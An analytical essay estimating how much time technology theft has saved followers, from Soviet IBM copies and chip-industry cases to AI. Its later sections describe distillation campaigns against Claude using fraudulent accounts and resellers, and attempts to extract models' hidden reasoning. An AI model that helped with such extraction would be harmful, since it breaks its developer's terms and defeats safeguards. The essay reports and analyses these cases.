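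According to the report, designers in 12 industries asked for particular documents or machines. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, approved the requests, set a priority and a maximum price for each, and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry or another collector. In the early 1980s the commission allowed up to 4.5 million roubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, reportedly saving several hundred person-years of work.

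According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the collectors fully or partly met about a third of all requests each year. Weiss puts the share at two-thirds to three-quarters, but only for Line X, the KGB's technology collectors, and perhaps over a longer period. From 1976 to 1980 the various collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests.

Each ministry then estimated its savings, which totalled 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over those five years. The aviation and radar industries reported that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them 35 million roubles and about five years in developing a new radar. Stolen material shortened or removed a stage of research in more than a thousand projects a year, sometimes saving two or three years.

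These figures come from people with reasons to exaggerate. The ministries had asked for the material and had to justify the expense, and they measured their progress against a hypothetical schedule. The American authors conceded that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but thought the totals conservative because the ministries left out capital costs and counted each saving for only one year. The Americans, too, wanted to show that the losses were serious. A year later the Pentagon claimed that the exports it had blocked in 1985 could have saved the Soviet military up to $12 billion over a decade, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *East bloc illegally tried to acquire critical Western technology*.

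The published figures also do not show that the programme paid for itself. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for collection, or 2.5 billion over five years, and counted savings of 1.4 billion over the same period. It probably spent much less than it set aside, since most requests went unmet, and the savings figure covers only part of what it obtained.

They also don't show that weapons arrived sooner. The report states that the "basic time for fielding" advanced Soviet weapons stayed about the same. Designers may have used the time they saved to attempt more complicated weapons, or research may not have been the stage that determined how long fielding took.

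Relying on stolen technology also made the Soviet Union vulnerable to sabotage. In January 1982 Weiss proposed that the CIA use Vetrov's list of unmet Soviet requests to supply products that would pass inspection and fail later. He writes that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment and that flawed plans disrupted chemical plants, but he is not a neutral judge of an operation he proposed. Western governments also used Vetrov's information to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X collapsed in Europe.

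### Would Soviet designs have done better?

Supporters of the decision to copy IBM could point to the software. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978, as well as many Western application programs. An incompatible Soviet computer, however good, would have had far fewer programs. In 1973 the CIA called the decision sound and blamed the delays on poor components, outdated production methods and weak coordination. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, described the machines as backward but of considerable technological and economic importance.

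Several Western companies also built successful computers on IBM's architecture, so following another firm's design did not by itself keep a manufacturer seven years behind. These companies had better components than the Soviet industry and could buy what they lacked.

Supercomputers give a rough idea of how the Soviet Union might have done without copying, because its engineers relied more on their own designs there. The first American commercial model, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976. The CIA did not expect a Soviet equivalent before 1985, which implied a lag of at least nine years, longer than for the IBM copies. The comparison is imperfect, since a supercomputer is harder to build and CoCom's rules kept the most powerful Western machines out of the Soviet Union. Soviet designers could also do well with the parts they had. The M-10, which Mikhail Kartsev designed in Moscow, may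 have been the most powerful computer in the country in the 1970s.

More money for such designers might have produced better individual machines, but those machines would have depended on the same chip factories and disk makers. According to Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only keep the lag from growing. Dropping IBM's designs would not have removed that constraint, so a wholly Soviet family of computers would probably have arrived at least as late and had less software to run.

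## How much time has theft saved in the chip industry since 2000?

Soviet engineers found American chips easier to understand than to manufacture, and the main chip-theft cases since 2000 have also concerned manufacturing. A modern chip goes through several hundred steps of coating, printing, etching and heating, and its maker keeps a recipe specifying the equipment and conditions for each. Companies usually announce when a new process enters production, so a follower's lag is easier to measure than in most industries.

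### SMIC and TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest maker of chips designed by other firms. In 2000 Richard Chang founded a rival in Shanghai, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), just after TSMC had bought his Taiwanese chipmaker. SMIC hired more than 100 people from TSMC and began commercial production in January 2002, less than two years after it was founded.

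TSMC sued in California in December 2003, accusing SMIC of infringing its patents and of getting recruits from TSMC to bring process secrets. The companies settled in January 2005, when SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years. In 2006 TSMC sued again, alleging that SMIC had broken the settlement and used TSMC's secrets in newer processes. A California jury found for TSMC in November 2009. Within days SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and to hand over shares and warrants for about a tenth of the company, and its chief executive, Richard Chang, resigned.

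Neither the jury nor the companies said how much time SMIC had saved. SMIC also obtained processes lawfully. In December 2001 it arranged to license a 180-nanometre process from Chartered, a Singaporean chipmaker, and in 2007 it licensed a 45-nanometre process from IBM. (These labels once described the size of a chip's smallest features but now mostly name a generation.) SMIC started commercial production only a month after the Chartered deal, too soon for the deal to have made that possible. If SMIC had relied on Chartered alone, it would probably have been ready about a year later, so a year is a reasonable guess for how much time TSMC's secrets and former staff saved it at the beginning.

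The approximate dates of volume production show how SMIC did afterwards.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 2002 | 3 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2009–10 | 3–4 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| 16 nm (TSMC), 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021–22 | 3–4 |

SMIC stayed three to four years behind for two decades, much like the Soviet computer makers who copied each IBM generation. It may have needed TSMC's secrets to keep even that pace in the early years, but they did not help it close the gap.

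### An engineer who changed sides twice

Liang Mong-song, one of TSMC's leading research engineers, left the company in February 2009 after 17 years. He taught at a South Korean university with close ties to Samsung, then openly joined Samsung in July 2011. TSMC sued him that year. Experts whom TSMC commissioned to compare the two companies' processes found that Samsung's had grown more like TSMC's from one generation to the next. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year and from passing on TSMC's secrets.

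By then Samsung had already benefited. It had trailed TSMC by roughly a year at 28 nm, but early in 2015 it began volume production of 14 nm chips, several months before TSMC's equivalent, and won part of Apple's business with them. Samsung had therefore gained about a year and a half on TSMC. Liang's contributions probably explain only part of that gain, because Samsung had also developed processes jointly with IBM and had concentrated on 14 nm while TSMC put a major effort into an intermediate generation. TSMC had regained the lead by the time 7 nm chips went into production in 2018.

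Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC in October 2017, when the company was having trouble making 28 nm chips reliably. In December 2020 he wrote a resignation letter because he was upset that SMIC had appointed another TSMC veteran above him without consulting him. The letter leaked, but he stayed. He claimed that in about three years his team had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm, work that would normally take a company ten years or more.

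This is one of the few explicit estimates of time saved in the industry, and it comes from a man defending his record. TSMC took about seven years to get from 28 nm to 7 nm, not ten. SMIC took six or seven, counting from its first 28 nm chips in 2015 rather than from Liang's arrival. Liang still probably saved SMIC time, perhaps two or three years, since it had stalled before he came and had to make 7 nm chips without the most advanced printing machines. No court has found that he took secrets to SMIC, so the whole gain may have come from tacit knowledge and good management.

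### The factory that lost its suppliers

Micron, an American company, and its South Korean rivals Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's DRAM, the main working memory of computers. In 2016 local authorities in the Chinese province of Fujian set up a company called Fujian Jinhua to make DRAM, with a planned investment of more than $5 billion. Jinhua had no DRAM process of its own and paid the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop one. Stephen Chen, who ran the project at UMC, had previously headed Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. He recruited engineers from the subsidiary, and one of them took hundreds of confidential files.

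In October 2018, when Jinhua's factory was almost ready, the American government barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Engineers from the American toolmakers left within days. UMC suspended its work on the process, and Jinhua could not start volume production as planned. American prosecutors valued the stolen secrets at up to $8.75 billion, but by then the theft had not helped Jinhua get a product to market any sooner.

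In June 2020 a Taiwanese court convicted UMC and three engineers, but in 2022 an appeal court cut UMC's fine by four-fifths and acquitted one of the engineers. In the United States, UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua settled with Micron in December 2023. In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua, finding that the government had not proved the company's part in the theft. By then Jinhua had been cut off from its suppliers for more than five years.

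Since Jinhua never got to use the process on a large scale, nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### CXMT and the twelve pages of notes

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which started up in Hefei the same year, has become China's largest DRAM maker. Its share of the world market rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

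South Korean prosecutors have charged ten people with helping CXMT obtain Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process, which Samsung was the first in the world to develop. 채 (2026) reports in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* that an engineer named Park copied details of the process by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook in September 2016 and took them to CXMT. He is now a fugitive in China. CXMT offered the engineers it recruited at least double their old pay after tax, and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won, about $2 million.

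Prosecutors also have what they describe as CXMT's original plan, which was to get the recipe by September 2016, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* reported that Samsung had spent five years and well over a billion dollars on the process. The plan therefore allowed ten months for development that had taken Samsung five years, an apparent saving of just over four years. But managers have a reason to promise their superiors early dates, and the prosecutors who quote the plan want the theft to look valuable.

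Prosecutors date CXMT's mass production of 18 nm DRAM to 2023, almost seven years after Park's notes and about five years later than planned. If that date is right, CXMT took longer to reach mass production with the recipe than Samsung had taken without it. The date is disputable, though, because CXMT announced in September 2019 that it was mass-producing 19 nm-class DRAM, which would make it only about a year late. Each company defines these labels for itself, so a one-nanometre difference does not mean much. It is also unclear how much the 2019 product relied on Samsung's technology, since CXMT had lawfully acquired technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker.

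### How much did the notes add to what the engineers remembered?

Most of the defendants deny knowing that CXMT had a stolen recipe. They argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. If so, CXMT saved time mainly by hiring those engineers.

CXMT's first recipe, which its engineers wrote from memory, was poor. 이 (2026) reports in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* that it had 536 steps and grew to 615 after the company hired a specialist in ion implantation (firing atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties). 채 reports that once Park had joined, CXMT completed the 615 steps quickly and hardly changed their order afterwards. The recipe written from memory was therefore 79 steps short, and some of its 536 steps were probably wrong as well.

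Jeon, a former Samsung employee who planned factory investments for most of his 28 years there, has given much of the evidence against CXMT. At his first trial he claimed that engineers could reproduce a recipe from memory. On appeal he said this was impossible and testified that he was "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's. In October 2026 the appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he was cooperating in other CXMT cases. He therefore had something to gain by changing his account. He also admitted that he had no experience of any process newer than 40 nm.

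Jeon based his certainty on CXMT's spending rather than on chemistry. In 2018 CXMT invested 1.5 trillion won in equipment in what the industry calls a one-pass investment, and he argued that no company would do that without a recipe that was sure to work. His argument is persuasive if one-pass means ordering all the equipment for a production line at once, as 채 explains it. It is weaker if the term means buying the minimum needed for trial production, as 진 (2026) defines it in *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*. Either way, a recipe lists the machines that each step needs, so a company that trusts it can order equipment while development continues. If the wait for equipment determines how long the whole project takes, ordering early may save more time than the recipe saves in the laboratory.

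Even with the stolen recipe, CXMT still had much to do. Asia Business Daily reported that the company also obtained technology from SK Hynix, and that it kept checking what it had and modifying it to suit its own factory. Tom's Hardware judged that the Samsung material could have greatly shortened the time needed to reach an acceptable yield but would not have removed the need for validation.

A reasonable guess is that Park's notes saved CXMT one to four years, though no court or company has tested this rough estimate. A DRAM wafer takes about three months to go through all its steps. If CXMT would have needed five to fifteen more full runs to correct its recipe without the notes, they saved it 15 to 45 months. Testing groups of steps separately is faster, but CXMT might have needed more runs because, according to Jeon, it had no laboratory of its own at the start. The estimate does not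 include the time CXMT saved by hiring the engineers.

The courts may not settle how many months CXMT gained. In February 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court sent back the case of Kim, CXMT's first head of development, because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. On 3 December 2026 prosecutors asked for ten years in prison for one former Samsung engineer and seven for another. They had already asked for three to fifteen years for four others. The first engineer's lawyer replied that no email, message or file record showed he had handled the documents. The second engineer's lawyer argued that he had drawn diagrams for only the first 309 steps and that nobody had ever tested them in manufacturing. The court plans to give its verdict on 17 February 2027, but it will rule only on who broke the law.

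CXMT has meanwhile moved beyond anything in Park's notes. In November 2026, *中 CXMT, 차세대 '4F²' D램 시제품 검증···연내 고객사 공급* (김, 2026) reported that the company had validated a prototype DRAM whose memory cells take up a third less area than those in the standard layout. Samsung and SK Hynix are also still developing this kind of DRAM, and a process recipe from 2016 would be little help with it. Unlike Soviet computer makers, CXMT seems to have used the stolen process to get started and then built up a research staff that can work on new designs.

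### China's attempt to copy ASML

Factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the smallest features on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype machine in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

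Former ASML engineers built it, some working under false names. People who knew the project told Reuters that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without them. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras filmed their desks. Reuters could not establish whether ASML had taken legal action against any former employee in the programme, so it is not clear how much of this was theft.

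The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. Those 18 years are not comparable to China's three to five, because a working chip from a prototype is a much easier goal than commercial production. A prototype ASML machine had already printed one layer of a test chip that AMD and IBM announced in early 2008.

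| Milestone | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 |
| First working chip from a prototype | 2008 | 2028 (official target) or 2030 |
| Commercial chips | 2019 | No public date |

ASML's technology took about seven years to go from prototype to first chip. China hopes to take three to five, which would save two to four years. The next stage, from first chip to commercial chips, took ASML 11 years. If China shortened it in the same proportion, it would have commercial chips between about 2033 and 2038.

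Part of any saving would come from knowing that the method works. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China is not starting from zero because commercial EUV already exists. Reuters contrasted the 2030 date with analysts' belief that China would need a decade to match the West in chips. That comparison has the same weakness as Judge Kaufman's in 1951, because the analysts may have been wrong.

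News since then suggests that the 2028 target will be hard to meet. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, found in August that the prototype had still not produced any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put at three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines have used about 250 watts or more. Its early machines ran at around 10 watts in about 2012, seven years before EUV machines produced commercial chips. The Shenzhen laboratory may have a better light source than the start-up's, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reached a similar conclusion.

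The optics may take even longer. Carl Zeiss in Germany supplies ASML's mirrors, each of which takes months to make, and Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain comparable ones.

Access to older machines has not let China catch up quickly. Its chipmakers have long owned ASML's immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and print through a layer of water, so its engineers could study them freely. ASML began selling such machines in the mid-2000s, but China started mass-producing its own only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James writes that China makes five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. Some of the 20-year lag arose because Chinese factories didn't need domestic machines while they could buy Dutch ones, which they could do until export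 controls tightened.

### Why losses in dollars say nothing about years

Most public estimates of the damage from technology theft are in money. The best known come from the IP Commission, a private American group led by former officials. In 2017 it put the yearly cost to the American economy at between $225 billion and $600 billion. Trade-secret theft accounted for $180 billion to $540 billion of that, and counterfeit goods and pirated software for the rest. The trade-secret figures are 1% and 3% of American national income. The commission took these percentages from an earlier study, which based them on comparisons with other illicit activities such as corruption and drug trafficking. Nobody had added up actual thefts or estimated when each thief would otherwise have had the technology.

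Even a careful estimate of the money lost would not show how much time was saved. Suppose one theft brings a rival's product forward by 36 months in a small market, where the victim loses $2 million in sales a month, or $72 million in total. A second theft brings a product forward by one month in a market where the victim loses $500 million a month. The second theft costs the victim about seven times as much but saves one thirty-sixth of the time.

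Chen and Hsiao, in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*, report that South Korean prosecutors estimated the CXMT leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.56 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. If CXMT would otherwise have had no such product to sell that year, the figure would be the same whether the theft saved it two years or ten. 유 (2026), in *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야*, an article on public demand for harsher sentences, reports estimated losses of tens of trillions of won for the whole South Korean economy. Prosecutors and victims both have reasons to favour high estimates.

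### What the successful followers had

| Follower | Position at the start | Experienced recruits | Access to equipment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | New firm, about 3 years behind | More than 100 from TSMC | Bought abroad | Quick start, then a steady lag |
| Samsung | About 1 year behind TSMC | Liang | Bought abroad | Ahead for one generation |
| Jinhua | New firm, no DRAM | From Micron, through UMC | Cut off in 2018 | Planned production stopped |
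| CXMT | New firm, no DRAM | From Samsung and SK Hynix | Bought abroad while it built up | Large producer |
| EUV project | No working machine | From ASML | Second-hand parts | Prototype without chips |

All five had plenty of money and people who had done the work before, so neither explains why some did better than others, though a poorly funded follower would not have got this far. Access to equipment is the clearest remaining difference between Jinhua and CXMT, which were founded in the same year to make the same product with government backing. The United States restricted equipment for making DRAM at 18 nm and below in October 2022, but by then CXMT had been buying foreign machines for years. The comparison is imperfect because Jinhua also lost UMC, whose team was developing its process.

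Distance from the frontier had a mixed effect. Samsung was close enough to use what Liang knew almost immediately, but it had only a year or so to make up. CXMT started from nothing and may have saved several years. In East Germany, by contrast, stolen information helped least in the industries that were furthest behind. But East Germany could not freely buy Western chipmaking machines, while CXMT could, and the makers of those machines had built much of the necessary skill into them. The EUV project's position is more like East Germany's, since nobody will sell it the machine it needs.

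## How large are AI leads now, and how much has copying narrowed them?

American companies make the strongest AI models. By most measures published in 2026, the best Chinese models were between four and eight months behind, a much shorter lag than in chips or jet engines. American companies and officials attribute the short lag in large part to copying, but Chinese developers also learn from published research, develop their own ideas and have rented large numbers of American chips abroad.

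### What there is to copy

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called *model weights*. Training adjusts these numbers, often more than a trillion of them, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the file for a leading model takes up several terabytes.

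OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and let customers use the models over the internet. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to download. The Beijing company Moonshot did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model.

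Making an AI model takes training data (the text, images and worked examples it learns from), compute (the computing power used to train and run it) and algorithmic insights (methods and know-how, such as the model's design and the order of the training steps). Toner notes that an insight may fit in a single sentence, which makes it far easier to steal than the 615 steps of a memory-chip recipe.

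*Distillation* means training one model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), engineers inside a company can also use the stronger model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. A competitor usually sees only the finished text, so it learns less from each answer. It also doesn't get the weights and still has to train its own model.

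### The measured gaps

Three organisations have published estimates of AI leads in months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by its British counterpart AISI, compared the hacking ability of leading open-weight models with that of the most advanced models. The research group Epoch AI tracks Chinese and American models on an index that combines many tests. Its report *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight and closed models.

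| Source | Follower compared with leader | Period | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models | Average since 2023 | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight with closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Open-weight with closed models, hacking only | First half of 2026 | 4–7 |

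CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. To measure the gap in time, CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

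DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months, but the company chose which tests to report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that were not public, so developers could not have trained on those questions. On one of the non-public tests, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%. On a well-known public science test, the scores were 96% and 90%.

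Gaps in test scores can also make a lead look smaller than it is. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Two models that get nearly everything right will have close scores even if one reached that level much earlier.

Even with a good index, a gap in points is hard to convert into months. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took roughly eight months to make that gain, twice the lag Edwards and Emberson report. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models arrive in jumps. Matching a follower with the next weaker American model, which is usually older, makes the lag look too long, and matching it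 with the next stronger one makes it look too short. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each set of models and measure the distance between the lines.

The lag also varies with the task. When Kimi K3 came out, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of website design and similar coding, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American testing centres reported that it was well behind in cyberattacks, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it never took full control of its target in 41 attempts, while the American models did so in 20 on average. The two centres did not estimate the lag in months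 from these results.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its figures open-weight models have gained ground, mainly on short tasks. On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months earlier, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noted that the lag was somewhat longer in extended simulated attacks. Epoch AI's figure for the open-weight lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four. CAISI's trend lines show a fairly steady American lead of about eight months.

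All these figures use release dates. American companies sometimes use models internally before they release them, so their actual lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies hold theirs back for just as long.

### Catching up without distillation

Chinese developers can learn a lot from published papers. Google researchers published the idea of distillation in 2015 and, in 2017, the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. American companies now publish less about their best methods, but new developers no longer have to discover the basic ones themselves.

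Released weights also help companies catch up. After Moonshot posted Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, any competitor could study the model's design, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* did. A company can also start from a downloaded model instead of training one from scratch. Since the strongest American models are closed, released weights mostly help Chinese companies keep up with one another.

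Toner told the senators that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads to new employers and other countries. This is how Liang Mong-song's knowledge of chipmaking reached Samsung and then SMIC, and it can be legal. Knowledge may spread this way even faster in AI, because a recruit who remembers which training methods work and which don't can save a new employer months of failed experiments.

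Some of China's progress in AI is original. Toner called Chinese AI scientists genuinely innovative and warned against policies that assume they rely solely on theft. Z.ai attributes the performance of its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, to a new design that lets a model with 750 billion weights match others with two to three trillion. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. DeepSeek probably did not get that advantage from distillation, because a model's answers contain little information about how to run it cheaply. However, low prices can also reflect thin profit margins.

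### The known thefts

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner, who described the case to the Senate, did not name the intruder or anyone who used the information. Without knowing who used it, if anyone did, we can't estimate how much time the theft saved. Methods from 2023 would also have lost much of their value by 2026, as competitors published or rediscovered them.

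In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips. Toner thinks stolen chip designs are of limited use to a thief who cannot get them made in a leading factory, and TSMC runs most of those. Ding's files may have contained useful ideas about connecting chips into large systems, but no Chinese chip or model is publicly known to have arrived sooner because of them.

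The data stolen from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, may have been more immediately useful. In early April 2026 hackers took about four terabytes, much of it probably suitable for training advanced models. A follower could use such data without a special factory, but again nobody has shown that one did.

None of these thefts involved the weights of a leading model, which would have given the thief its abilities without any training.

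### What Chinese companies took from Claude

The evidence for distillation is much more detailed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made larger accusations. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) gives the new figure for Alibaba, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives the one for Moonshot.

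| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's report | What the company wanted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, and grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | September 2026 | Peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day |
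| Moonshot | Over 23 million | September 2026 | Passed its own customers' conversations to Claude |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the distillation among ordinary requests. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

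DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A developer can use such explanations to train a model to reason. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. By comparison, the American firms Mansfield studied needed about a year to learn how a rival's new product worked.

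Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. In September, OpenAI added that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, and Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about distillation in November. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the accused companies' competitors and the American government.

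Whether this counts as theft or standard industry practice is also open to dispute (Fortune, 2026). The companies certainly took know-how without the owner's consent, and they broke a contract, because Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to train competing models. Toner thinks that recreating a rival's training data this way might also count as taking trade secrets.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the companies gained. If each answer were 1,000 words long, 16 million of them would total 16 billion words, less than 1% of the trillions that go into a leading model, so distillation cannot have replaced basic training. But developers can use the answers later, when they teach a model to reason or write code, and a fairly small set of good examples can make a large difference then. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges of the three companies in February, yet two months later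 CAISI found its new model the most capable Chinese one it had tested. Anthropic may have missed some of DeepSeek's traffic.

### How much time did distillation save?

The US National Security Agency and two other agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' strategy for developing models in a joint advisory, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on distillation.

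Toner disagreed in April. She accepted that the companies distilled American models and benefited from it, but thought this was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason they could follow so closely. Her judgement predates the September figures, which were far higher. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has a reason to stress what they took. Neither Anthropic nor Toner estimated how many months distillation saved the companies.

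The best way to measure how much distillation helps would be to train the same model twice, once with distilled answers and once without. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a leading Chinese model. But in 2026 American companies made their models harder to distil, which offers a rough substitute for that experiment.

Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible and that Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year. That suggests a delay of about a month, only partly due to the safeguards. If so, Z.ai's schedule depended on distilled answers. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which turned to Google's and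 Meta's newest models instead.

These delays probably understate how much time distillation saved, because the companies had already collected many answers and could still get more from other American models. But the delays could also be exaggerated, since staff at a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame a rival's safeguards.

Kimi K3's uneven abilities are weaker evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why it did so much worse at hacking than American models. That makes sense, because safeguards in the public versions of those models block many hacking requests, so a distiller would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may have put more effort into the coding tasks that its customers pay for.

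### Are chips the real constraint?

Chinese companies may be behind mainly because they have less compute. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough comparable ones. But until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

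A simple example shows why the effects of compute and distillation are hard to tell apart. Suppose a follower has a quarter of the compute that the leader used for a model, and better methods, which the follower can learn from papers, halve the compute needed for the same ability every six months. The follower can then match the model after 12 months without copying anything. If distillation also halves the compute the follower needs, it can match the model after six months. At this rate of improvement, the lag is 6 × log₂(*r*) months, where *r* is the compute the follower would need at the start, after any saving from distillation, divided by the compute it has.

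| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag without distillation (months) | Lag with distillation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 | 0 |
| One quarter | 12 | 6 |
| One eighth | 18 | 12 |

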